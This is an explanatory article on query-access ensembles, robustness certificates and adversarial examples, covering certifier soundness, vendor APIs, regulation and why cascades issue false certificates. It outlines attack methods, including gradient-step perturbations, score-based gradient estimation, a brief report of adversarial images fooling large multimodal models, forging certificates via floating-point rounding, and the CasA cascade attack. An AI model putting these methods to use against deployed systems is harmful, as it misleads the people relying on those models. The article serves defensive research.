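# Query-access ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples

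## Adversarial examples, robustness certificates and ensembles

A query-access ensemble combines the answers of several machine-learning models into one, using only those answers and not the models' weights or inner workings. One reason to build such an ensemble is to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Some models come with a certifier, a program that can prove, for a particular input, that no small change will alter the model's label. Much of the subject concerns what happens to those proofs when an engineer combines several models into an ensemble.

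### One picture, slightly changed

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. The researchers then shifted the photograph's colour values up or down by about one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon.

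For every input value, the attack computes which direction increases the model's error and moves the value one small step that way. The effects of these steps add up: if a neuron takes n input values through weights of average size m, steps of size ε can shift its total by ε·m·n, and for a photograph n can be many thousands. The harm depends on choosing the direction of each step. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so mistakes of this kind seldom happen by accident.

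Models have remained vulnerable to adversarial examples over several generations. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used basic attack techniques from about a decade ago to make GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 misread images that look ordinary to people.

### What counts as a small change

An exact statement about robustness requires a norm, which measures the distance between inputs, and a radius ε, which limits that distance. The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Most of the literature uses one of two norms.

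The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide these by 255 before measuring distances, which is why radii are written as fractions such as 8/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in the image at once by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

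The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 radius limits all the changes combined. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 values. Under an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the attacker can move one value by 36 steps or every value by about 0.65 of a step. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows the attacker to move all 3,072 values by 8 steps, an ℓ2 distance of about 443/255, which is roughly twelve times as far. A radius therefore means little without its norm, and results for different norms are not directly comparable. A guarantee for either ball does not cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign.

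### Local robustness and certifiers

Write F(x) for the label that a model gives to the input x. The model is ε-locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The definition of robustness does not mention the correct label. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) explains that nobody knows how to specify mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would have little need for the network. The requirement that small changes leave the label unchanged can be written mathematically. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can therefore be both confidently wrong and robust at x. Such a model stays wrong throughout the ball around x.

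A certifier adds a second output to the model. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) writes the combined output as a pair, (label, 1) or (label, 0). The second value is 1 if the certifier has established local robustness at the input and 0 if it has not, so a 0 does not prove that the model lacks robustness there.

A 0 means that the certifier failed to prove robustness, which can happen even when the model is robust. Suppose a model with two classes picks the class by the sign of a single number, f(x), and moving the input a distance d can never change f by more than K·d. The label then cannot flip within a distance of |f(x)|/K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this rule to certify its networks. Let f(x) be 0.3 and the radius of interest 0.14, which is close to 36/255. If the smallest valid K is 1, the label cannot change within a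 distance of 0.3, so the model is robust at x. But the certifier may have only a crude estimate of K, typically the product of separate bounds for each layer of the network. If that product is 4, the certifier can guarantee a distance of only 0.075, so it returns 0 even though the model is robust at x. At another input it may return 0 because an adversarial example exists, and the output is the same in both cases.

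It is far worse for a certifier to return 1 at an input where the model is not locally robust than to return 0 at an input where it is. A certifier is sound if it never makes the first error. Since a certifier that always returns 0 is sound, a useful one must also return 1 often.

Mangal and colleagues point out that a 1 at x is a claim about every neighbour of x, including neighbours where the certifier returns 0. Suppose x gets (panda, 1) and some x′ inside its ball gets (gibbon, 0). The certifier is unsound because the label changed within the radius it had guaranteed, even though no two of its certificates contradict each other.

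A program that issues robustness certificates can be unsound even when the theorem behind it is correct. Proofs in this field usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that someone who controls a network's weights can exploit the rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Bugs can also produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one widely known certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed inside the certified radius.

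### Why certifiers miss cases, and the main kinds

A certifier that returned 1 at every robust input would have to decide exactly whether an input is robust. This is computationally hard for ReLU networks, the most common type. A ReLU neuron passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we fix which of these each neuron does, the whole network becomes linear, and a standard method can quickly determine whether the input is robust. But 50 neurons that could each do either give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

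Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains hard for small networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) covers the related question of whether any input from a given set can produce an output in a given set, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the hardness result to networks only four neurons wide. These are worst-case results, and exact verifiers do exist. They use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards whole groups at a time, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Most certifiers for larger networks therefore solve an easier, approximate problem and sometimes return zero unnecessarily.

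Three approaches dominate:

- Bound propagation starts from the ε-ball and carries limits on what each neuron can output through the network layer by layer; Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, trained networks to do well on bounds of this kind.
- Lipschitz methods bound how fast the model's scores can change, as in the calculation with K above.
- Randomized smoothing replaces the model's label with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

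Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods need the weights of the network. Smoothing needs only its answers.

### Scoring a model on a test set

Two measures recur in the literature. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies. Empirical robust accuracy (ERA) is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a given attack finds no adversarial example in the ε-ball. The example below uses an invented test set of ten inputs, with the same radius and norm throughout.

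| Input | Label correct? | Certificate | Attack succeeds? | Counts for CRA | Counts for ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | yes | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 9 | no | 1 | not needed | no | no |
| 10 | no | 0 | not needed | no | no |

Ordinary accuracy is 8 out of 10, CRA is 5 out of 10 and ERA is 7 out of 10. Input 9 has a certificate but is misclassified, so it does not count towards CRA. Inputs 6 and 7 have identical entries in the table, but the model may be robust at input 6, with a certifier too crude to prove it, while input 7 may have an adversarial example that the attack failed to find. True robust accuracy would then be 6 out of 10, which is between CRA and ERA.

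With a sound certifier, ERA cannot fall below CRA. If an input counts towards CRA, the model labels it correctly and soundness guarantees that every point in the ball gets the same label. No attack confined to the ball can change that label, so the input also counts towards ERA. True robust accuracy lies between the two.

The same argument provides a test for certifiers, because an ERA below CRA proves that the certifier is unsound. Suppose an attack on the same ten inputs also changed the labels of certified inputs 1, 2 and 3. ERA would drop to 4 out of 10, below the CRA of 5. If the attack had changed only the label of input 1, the certifier would still be unsound, but ERA would be 6 out of 10, above CRA. It is therefore useful to check certified inputs one by one, since the totals can hide such failures.

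A high ERA can overstate robustness because it depends on the attack used. Wong and colleagues noted in 2018 that stronger attacks had quickly broken many defences that had seemed to work. CRA does not depend on the attack, but it tends to be low. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 model, trained with extra computer-generated images, reaches 92.7% ordinary accuracy, but its CRA is 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with many more categories, their best figures at 36/255 are 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% CRA. Researchers try ensembles largely because of gaps like these.

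### Why ensembles help, and why an attacker changes the sum

An ensemble combines several models, its members, into one, usually to raise accuracy. Suppose three members are each right on 80% of inputs, they err independently, and the ensemble returns the majority label. The majority is right whenever at least two members are, which happens 89.6% of the time. With five such members, the figure is 94.2%. If all the members err on exactly the same inputs, the ensemble stays at 80% however many there are. The gain comes entirely from members that err on different inputs, so Mangal and colleagues describe ensembling as a well-known way to raise accuracy provided the members are diverse enough.

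That calculation applies to inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can search the whole ball around a chosen x and needs only one point where the majority is wrong. Two members that almost never fail together on ordinary photographs may still both fail at some point in nearly every ball, and their accuracy on ordinary test data would not reveal this.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging several networks would cancel out their individual quirks. They trained twelve networks on MNIST with different random seeds and attacked the ensemble with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The ensemble got 91.1% of the altered digits wrong. When they attacked only one of the twelve networks, the ensemble still got 87.9% wrong, so an attack on one network mostly carried over to the rest. A single network of a similar type had an error rate of 89.4% under the same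 kind of attack. Twelve networks that differ only in their random seeds are about the least diverse ensemble one could build, and more varied members might do better. But the result shows that an ensemble's robustness can't be inferred from its ordinary accuracy, so it has to be tested or proved for the combined model itself.

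## What query access means, and why deployed models often allow nothing more

Query access lets someone send a model inputs and read its outputs, but do nothing else. An engineer who wants to prove or test an ensemble's robustness must first find out what its members return. People often call a model that allows only query access a black box, but they use the phrase for two different situations.

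### Two uses of "black box"

In most of the literature on adversarial examples, it is the attacker who has only black-box access to the model. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which a company serves a model over the internet and an attacker who cannot see inside it sends altered inputs and studies the outputs. Decision-based attacks use only the returned labels to search for the boundary where the label changes. Score-based attacks also use the returned scores or class probabilities, because small differences in them show which changes to the input lower the correct answer's score.

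The defender in a query-access ensemble sees only the members' outputs, but this does not limit the attacker. The members might be models that anyone can download, combined by a program that ignores their weights. Mangal and colleagues built an attack against cascades, which try their members in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. The attack uses the members' gradients even though the cascade never does.

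A sound certificate covers every point in the ε-ball, so it holds however much the attacker knows. A defence that relies on hiding scores works only until the attacker finds another way to get them, for example by downloading a member. It is safer to assume the attacker has full access to every member, even when the defender does not.

### The formal definitions

At the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference, Mangal and colleagues defined a certifiable classifier as one that returns the pair (label, certificate) for one fixed radius and norm. They defined an ensembler as a function that takes N certifiable classifiers and returns a single certifiable classifier, which could itself be a member of a larger ensemble.

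An ensembler E is a query-access ensembler if, for every choice of members F₁, …, F_N, there is a function G such that for every input x

E(F₁, …, F_N)(x) = G(F₁(x), …, F_N(x)).

The combining rule G takes N pairs, but not x itself, and returns one pair. Because the number of labels is finite, G is a lookup table. With three members and ten classes, each member can return 20 different pairs, so the table has 20³ = 8,000 rows.

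The definition fixes G after the members but before the input x. An engineer may therefore choose a rule to suit the members, for example by giving more votes to the one that did best on a set of trial photographs, but the rule can't vary with the input. "Trust member 2 on dark photographs" is not a query-access rule, because darkness is a property of x that the pairs do not record. The definition lets someone study the members' weights while choosing G, and restricts access only when the finished ensemble makes predictions.

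An ensembler is soundness-preserving if the ensemble's certifier is sound whenever all its members' certifiers are sound. Some rules meet this condition trivially, such as always returning the certificate 0 or always copying the first member's pair. A slightly more useful rule returns a majority label and certifies it only when every member returns a 1 with that label. Suppose all three members of an ensemble return (panda, 1) at x. Since their certifiers are sound, each member labels every point in the ball a panda. The majority label is therefore panda throughout the ball, so the ensemble's certificate is correct.

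That rule certifies no more inputs than its weakest member does. Engineers want a rule that certifies more inputs than any single member, and mistakes happen when they design one. Mangal and colleagues proved that cascades do not preserve soundness and that a suitable weighted vote does.

The definition gives no guarantee if even one member's certifier is unsound. All the certificates must refer to the same ball. A certificate for a larger radius covers every smaller radius in the same norm, so if one member certifies at 8/255 and another at 4/255, the ensemble can use 4/255. An ℓ∞ certificate also covers the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the whole change. In the other direction, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers only an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√n, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image √n is about 55, so an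 ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 doesn't cover a change of even 1/255 in every colour value.

### What the definition excludes

Many ensembles average their members' scores. Such an ensemble isn't query-access in the formal sense, because it can answer differently on two inputs even when every member returns the same label and certificate for both. In the invented example below, each number is the score a member gives to "panda" when the only alternative is "gibbon", and every certificate is 0.

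| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Members' labels | Average | Ensemble's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | panda, panda, gibbon | 0.40 | gibbon |
| Input B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | panda, panda, gibbon | 0.73 | panda |

The members return identical pairs for A and B, so a lookup table would have to give both inputs the same answer. Mangal and colleagues therefore class score-averaging ensembles as white-box, although many commercial services return scores. The definition also rules out gradients, since the pairs do not contain them.

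It also rules out querying the model at other points. This excludes randomized smoothing, because two inputs can have the same label while their noisy copies have different majority labels. Many engineers would still call smoothing a black-box method, with some justification, because it needs no access to the model's internals. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses "black-box" in this wider sense. Its defender can only submit inputs and receive outputs, but may do so many times.

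Two narrower terms avoid the confusion. A single-query rule uses only each ensemble member's output on the given input, as Mangal and colleagues' definition requires. A multi-query method also sends the members many altered copies of that input.

The number of queries also depends on who does the smoothing. If a vendor smooths its own model, the customer gets a label and a certificate from one query, so a single-query rule can use that model as a member. Smoothing the finished ensemble from outside makes it a multi-query method. A vendor-smoothed model whose guarantee holds only with a stated probability is not sound in the strict sense. If each of three such members has a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate at an input, an ensemble that relies on all three has up to a 0.3% chance of relying on a false one.

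### A ladder of access

The table lists five kinds of access, with one method for each.

| What the defender can use | A method that uses it | What the method provides |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's label at x | Majority vote | A label without a guarantee |
| Each member's label and certificate at x | Weighted vote that counts certificates | A label and a certificate, sound if the members are |
| Each member's scores at x | Averaging the scores | A label without a guarantee |
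| Labels at many points near x | Randomized smoothing | A certificate that holds with a stated probability |
| Weights and architecture | Bound propagation through all the members together | A certificate for the combined model |

The order is only rough, because a defender who has scores at one point and a defender who has labels at a thousand points can each do things the other cannot.

Scores at many points nearly reveal the gradient. As Zhang, Yao and colleagues explain, a defender can add a small step to one input value, query the model again and divide the change in the output by the size of the step. Repeating this for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph estimates the whole gradient and takes about 3,000 queries. Attackers value scores highly because this method rarely works with labels. A tiny step nearly always leaves the label unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero.

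If a vendor returned a two-class model's score f(x) and published a valid limit K on how fast f can change, customers could calculate the certified distance |f(x)|/K themselves. The score alone is not enough, and calculating K requires the model's weights, so customers would have to trust the vendor's value.

### Why owners keep their models closed

Zhang, Yao and colleagues give privacy as one reason for allowing only queries. Someone who knows a model's details may be able to reconstruct some of its training data, which is serious if the data are medical records. They also point out that the usual robust training methods take a lot of computing power. Medicine has many trained models for different diseases, built from hundreds of brain-imaging datasets, and retraining them all would be impractical. So a defence that needs only queries may appeal even to an owner who has the weights.

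Another reason to restrict access is to make a model harder to copy. *ADS-C* (2026) considers an adversary who sends a classifier many unlabelled inputs, records the probabilities it returns and trains a new model to reproduce them. An answer of 70% panda and 25% bear contains information about how the model relates the two animals, which the label "panda" alone does not. An adversary who sees only the top label learns no more than they could from any other labeller of equal accuracy. Owners therefore have a reason to return only labels, and score-based attacks give them another.

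Owners who return scores have a reason to alter them, because an attacker can use scores to learn about the model's gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes a defence that controls how much the attacker can learn this way without changing the trained model. It aims to keep correct predictions correct and the scores usable. *ADS-C* also protects the probabilities, but it does not hinder an adversary who copies only labels.

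These defences are research proposals, but if a vendor adopted one, an ensemble that averages scores would be averaging numbers the vendor had altered to mislead someone else. An ensemble that votes on labels would be less affected, because the vendor has a strong incentive to keep the labels correct.

### What a commercial service returns

OpenAI, for example, offers APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) that return several kinds of answer. In October 2026 it made one of these, the Decisions API, generally available. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a service for questions with bounded answers about text, images and structured data. The service runs on the model GPT-6 Luna.

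*OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) sets out the three kinds of question that a developer can ask:

- A predicate question returns the probability that a condition holds, such as 0.92 that a photograph shows a damaged product.
- A choice question selects one option from a list that the developer wrote.
- A score question places the input on an ordered scale, such as the severity of a fault.

In one example, a customer complains that a shop charged them twice. The service assigns the complaint to the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a separate confidence value of 0.93. The developer's program can act automatically above some threshold and pass everything else to a person. TypeSafe, Perplexity and Cloudflare sell similar services, so an engineer could give several vendors' models the same list of options and combine their choices.

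OpenAI's more capable models can return less information. OpenAI's *Changelog* introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 as the company's most capable model, and warned that it does not support log probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to each piece of text it writes. Developers often use them as a rough measure of confidence. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who was using them this way for classification labels found that the field came back empty whenever they also asked for answers in a fixed format. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities at all. An ensemble built on scores may therefore stop working when its owner moves to a newer model, while one built on labels would at least still receive its inputs.

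GPT-6 Astra also doesn't accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. The formal definitions treat each member as a function, which always returns the same output for the same input, but a model that samples its answers may give the same photograph two different labels. Since x lies in its own ε-ball, such a model isn't locally robust at x for any radius, even zero. A customer who can't lower the temperature can ask several times and take the most common answer, but that is already a multi-query method.

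None of these outputs is a robustness certificate. A probability of 0.95 applies only to the input the model was given, and the model may answer differently on very similar inputs. Adversarial examples can also receive high confidence. For example, GoogLeNet labelled Goodfellow and colleagues' altered image of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An engineer who combines services like these gets labels, and sometimes scores, but not the certificates that Mangal and colleagues' definitions assume. Those must come from elsewhere, such as ensemble members that the engineer's own organisation trained to be certifiable, or a procedure that builds certificates from many queries.

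### What the defender gains

The restriction also has advantages for the defender. Mangal and colleagues stress modularity, since a query-access ensemble can combine a neural network, a decision tree and a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), each with its own method of certification. The members of white-box ensembles tend to come from one family of models, though this lets designers tune the method to that family. Vendors can also combine their models in a query-access ensemble without showing each other the weights. Those models may still make the same mistakes, which matters for the reasons given in the previous section.

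Members are also easy to replace. The proof that a rule preserves soundness covers every set of sound members, so if an engineer swaps one sound member for another, the ensemble's certificates remain valid without a new proof. A white-box certifier usually treats the ensemble as one large network, so the engineer has to rerun it on the whole ensemble after any change.

Only soundness carries over in this way. Accuracy, CRA and ERA depend on the particular members, so the engineer has to measure them again after every replacement. A new member with a high CRA may still lower the ensemble's CRA if it certifies different inputs from the others and the members no longer agree.

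### What dependence on vendors costs

The first cost is money. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens (the units of text or image by which vendors charge) and GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, costs $2. If one photograph and its question take 1,000 tokens, then ignoring charges for output, a query costs a hundredth of a cent on Luna and a fifth of a cent on Sol. At Sol's price, a single-query rule with three members costs $6 for a thousand photographs, while a multi-query method that sends 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph to one member costs $20,000. The multi-query method would still cost $1,000 at Luna's price.

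If the ensemble queries its members at the same time, it waits for the slowest one, and if it queries them in turn, the delays add up. Sometimes a member doesn't answer. If three services are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available together 99.7% of the time.

A missing answer creates a problem for certificates because the lookup table has no row for it. An engineer might let the remaining members vote, but that changes the ensemble's rule, and a certificate calculated from three members' answers at x holds only if the same three also answer at x′. The cautious choice is to return no label until every member has answered.

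Updates are harder to notice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. The company announced the fix and advised developers who send images to rerun their evaluations. But the models' names stayed the same, so programs that used them got the new behaviour without any code changes. Results from an attack test run on September 23 therefore apply to a system that no longer exists. The fix presumably improved the models' ordinary accuracy, but it may not have made them harder to attack.

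Some vendors let customers name an exact version, which is called pinning. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists dated versions of GPT-5.5, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and of many older models, but only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The name chat-latest points to whichever model currently serves ChatGPT, and OpenAI updates it regularly, which makes it unsuitable for serious robustness tests.

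Pinning doesn't stop a vendor from retiring a model. OpenAI's retirement schedule includes dated versions, such as the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which will stop working on December 11, 2026, six months after the company gave notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires something faster. The same schedule gives GPT-4.1 only three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models on representative requests. This is sensible, but it would reveal little about inputs chosen by an attacker, because representative requests come from ordinary use.

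A government can also remove a member with very little notice. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. An ensemble that needed either model would have lacked a member for nearly three weeks. Anyone who builds an ensemble from several vendors' models should choose a replacement for each member in advance and test the ensemble with it.

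### Trusting a vendor's certificate

Suppose a vendor did return certificates, and a customer received (panda, 1) for a CIFAR-sized photograph x at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The customer can refute the certificate by finding a photograph within that radius of x that gets another label. Finding one may take many queries, but anyone can then repeat the demonstration with two queries.

In practice, the customer cannot confirm the certificate by querying the model. Each of the 3,072 colour values can usually take 17 settings, from 8 steps below its original value to 8 steps above, so the ball contains about 17³⁰⁷² photographs, a number with roughly 3,780 digits. However many of these the customer tries, some possible model would give all the same answers and mislabel a photograph that the customer didn't try.

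That argument applies when the customer knows nothing about the model. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what a third party can certify with a limited number of queries, and identified classes of models for which finitely many are enough. For example, suppose the input is a single number and the customer knows that the model gives one label below some threshold and another above it. If the labels at x − ε and x + ε agree, the threshold does not lie between those points, so two queries are enough to prove that the model is robust at x.

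The proof depends on knowing the type of model. If a vendor keeps its architecture secret, customers may know only that the model is a large neural network, which is far too broad a description for such a proof. So in practice, a customer with query access can detect a false certificate but can't verify a true one.

A customer can still collect statistical evidence by attacking certified inputs chosen at random. If an attack could break 1% of certified inputs, it would fail on 300 random ones in a row only about 5% of the time. A customer who sees 300 failures and no successes can therefore be fairly confident that the attack breaks fewer than 1% of certified inputs. This result applies only to that attack and that version of the model, and a better attack might succeed much more often.

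Even an honest vendor's certifier may have flaws like those in the audit that Brau and colleagues describe. A dishonest vendor could also obtain false certificates by Murray's method, which requires only control of the network's weights, or run a sound certifier on one model and serve the labels of another. To rule out these problems, somebody independent would have to inspect the weights and the certifier, and check that they belong to the model that customers query.

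An engineer who doubts a vendor's certificates can replace them all with 0, which is trivially sound, and still count the model's labels in the ensemble's vote. If the ensemble's rule preserves soundness, its guarantee then depends only on the other members' certificates, though the ensemble will certify fewer inputs.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act mentions both adversarial examples and redundancy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices count as high-risk. Paragraph 4 of the article deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and allows providers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Paragraph 5 requires, where appropriate, measures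 to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err.

Redundancy helps when one vendor's service goes down and another takes over, but an attacker may make all the members of an ensemble fail together, so the two paragraphs together should not be read as endorsing ensembles against adversarial examples. The article also sets no radius, norm or minimum CRA, and it doesn't require a certificate. A provider could use an ensemble as part of a case for compliance, but would still need evidence that the ensemble resists attack.

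Under the original Act, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so a provider should check which date now applies to its system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. This voluntary guidance is mainly meant to give people a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows, so "black-box" describes the attacker's view of the model, not the defender's. The defences it discusses against adversarial examples include adversarial training (training a model on such examples), randomized smoothing and formal verification. Of these three, an engineer with query access can apply only smoothing, because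 the other two need the model's owner to take part.

Article 25 of the AI Act may help an engineer who needs more than query access. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This does not guarantee access to weights, but a provider that builds a high-risk system from other companies' models could use the agreement to ask for fixed versions, notice of updates and an independent audit of any certificates.

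## Cascades: using the first model that certifies its answer

A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. It certifies an input whenever any member does, so it usually appears to have a higher CRA than its best member. However, a cascade can return a false certificate even when every member's certifier is sound, so the CRA gains that Wong and colleagues reported as provable in 2018 were not provable.

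### How Wong and colleagues built their cascade

Wong and colleagues trained each network to lower an upper bound on the harm an attacker could do at each training example. They found that this acts as a heavy penalty on the network's weights. Many of the weights shrink to exactly zero, so even a large network ends up using only part of its capacity. The cascade was their way round the problem, since several networks could share the work that one could not do:

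1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. Remove every training example that this network can certify.
3. Train a new network on the examples that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough networks.

Step 2 removes a certified example even if its label is wrong. The finished cascade would stop at that network, so no later network would see the input.

To classify a new input, the cascade tries the networks in the order they were trained and returns the first certified label. If no network certifies the input, Wong and colleagues' algorithm outputs "no certificate", while Mangal and colleagues' version returns the last network's label with the certificate 0. Any attempt to repair the cascade depends on this difference.

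Wong and colleagues reported that cascades reduced robust error, which is 100% minus the CRA. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a cascade lowered the robust error of a single ResNet (a network with shortcut connections between its layers) from 46.1% to 36.4%. The previous best verified figure was 80%. At 8/255, the cascade lowered the ResNet's robust error from 78.2% to 71.0%.

The cascade raised the ResNet's ordinary error at 2/255 from 31.7% to 35.9%. Wong and colleagues expected this, because a cascade tends to bring the ordinary and certified error rates closer together. With their small CIFAR-10 network, both rates were 39.35%.

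Nobody seems to have questioned the cascade's certificates at the time. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer listed the cascade among three novel and significant improvements. Another worried at length that the paper's fast random estimates were not true guarantees, but did not ask whether the cascade's certificates were true guarantees either.

### A false certificate on a number line

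Suppose each input is a single number, the radius is 1 and the only labels are panda and gibbon. Member A labels everything up to 4 a panda and everything above 4 a gibbon. Member B does the same with its boundary at 8. Each member's certifier returns 1 when the input is more than 1 away from that member's boundary, so both certifiers are sound. The cascade tries A first.

| Input | Member A | Member B | Cascade |
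|---|---|---|---|
| below 3 | (panda, 1) | (panda, 1) | (panda, 1), from A |
| 3 to 4 | (panda, 0) | (panda, 1) | (panda, 1), from B |
| above 4, up to 5 | (gibbon, 0) | (panda, 1) | (panda, 1), from B |
| above 5, below 7 | (gibbon, 1) | (panda, 1) | (gibbon, 1), from A |
| 7 or above | (gibbon, 1) | not needed | (gibbon, 1), from A |

At input 4.8, A predicts gibbon but cannot certify that label, because its boundary is only 0.8 away. B certifies panda, so the cascade returns (panda, 1). At input 5.2, A's boundary is 1.2 away, so A certifies gibbon and the cascade returns (gibbon, 1). The two inputs are 0.4 apart, so the label changes within the distance of 1 that the cascade certified at 4.8.

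This cascade certifies every number on the line, even though its label changes at 5. All its certificates from just above 4 up to 6 are false.

Both members behaved correctly. B's certificate at 4.8 correctly guarantees that B returns panda everywhere from 3.8 to 5.8. But it does not guarantee that the cascade will use B's label throughout that range, and at 5.2 the cascade no longer does.

Mangal and colleagues' proof that cascades do not preserve soundness has the same structure. For two sound members F₀ and F₁, tried in that order:

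1. At x, F₀ returns the certificate 0 and F₁ returns (y, 1). The cascade therefore returns (y, 1).
2. At some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F₀ returns (y′, 1), where y′ ≠ y. The cascade therefore returns (y′, 1).
3. F₀ can be sound, because it issued no certificate at x, and at x′ its certificate requires only that it label the whole ball around x′ as y′.
4. F₁ can be sound, because it still gives x′ the label y.
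5. The cascade certified y at x and gives a different label within ε of x, so its certifier is unsound.

The number line shows that steps 1 and 2 can occur together, which is enough for the proof. Not every cascade has this fault; one with two identical members, for instance, never does.

Changing the order of the members does not help. If B goes first, it certifies 6.5 as a panda, and B alone is robust there because its boundary is 1.5 away. But at 7.2 B's boundary is only 0.8 away. B still labels the input a panda, but its certifier returns 0, so the cascade moves on to A, which certifies gibbon. The cascade therefore has an adversarial example at 6.5, namely 7.2, although B alone has none there. Adding a member can thus make a system less robust than its first model alone.

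### Certifying the choice of member

Later work avoids the problem by certifying the choice of model too. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes an architecture called ACE, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021. ACE has one model that is easy to certify, another with high ordinary accuracy, and a selector that decides which of them handles each input. The selector is either a small trained classifier or a test of how uncertain the certifiable model's output is. A certificate has to cover the selector as well as the certifiable model, so that no change within the radius can send the input to the other model. A separate selector reads the input itself, and certifying it usually requires its weights, so ACE isn't a query-access ensemble in the formal sense.

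Many current cascades have no certificates. Engineers build them to save computing power, using a small model for easy inputs and a large one for the rest. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) studies a system called Gatekeeper, which accepts the small model's label if its highest class probability reaches a threshold and otherwise uses the large model's label. An attacker can exploit the choice between models here too. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, the small model labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon with probability 0.79, and the large model labels it correctly. If the attacker alters the photograph so that the small model's probability rises by 0.01, the system outputs "gibbon", even though neither model's label has changed.

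### How the cascade attack works

Mangal and colleagues turned their proof into an attack called CasA. Given an input x that the cascade labels y, the attack first lists the members worth attacking. It then searches the ε-ball around x for a point where one of them answers with a label other than y.

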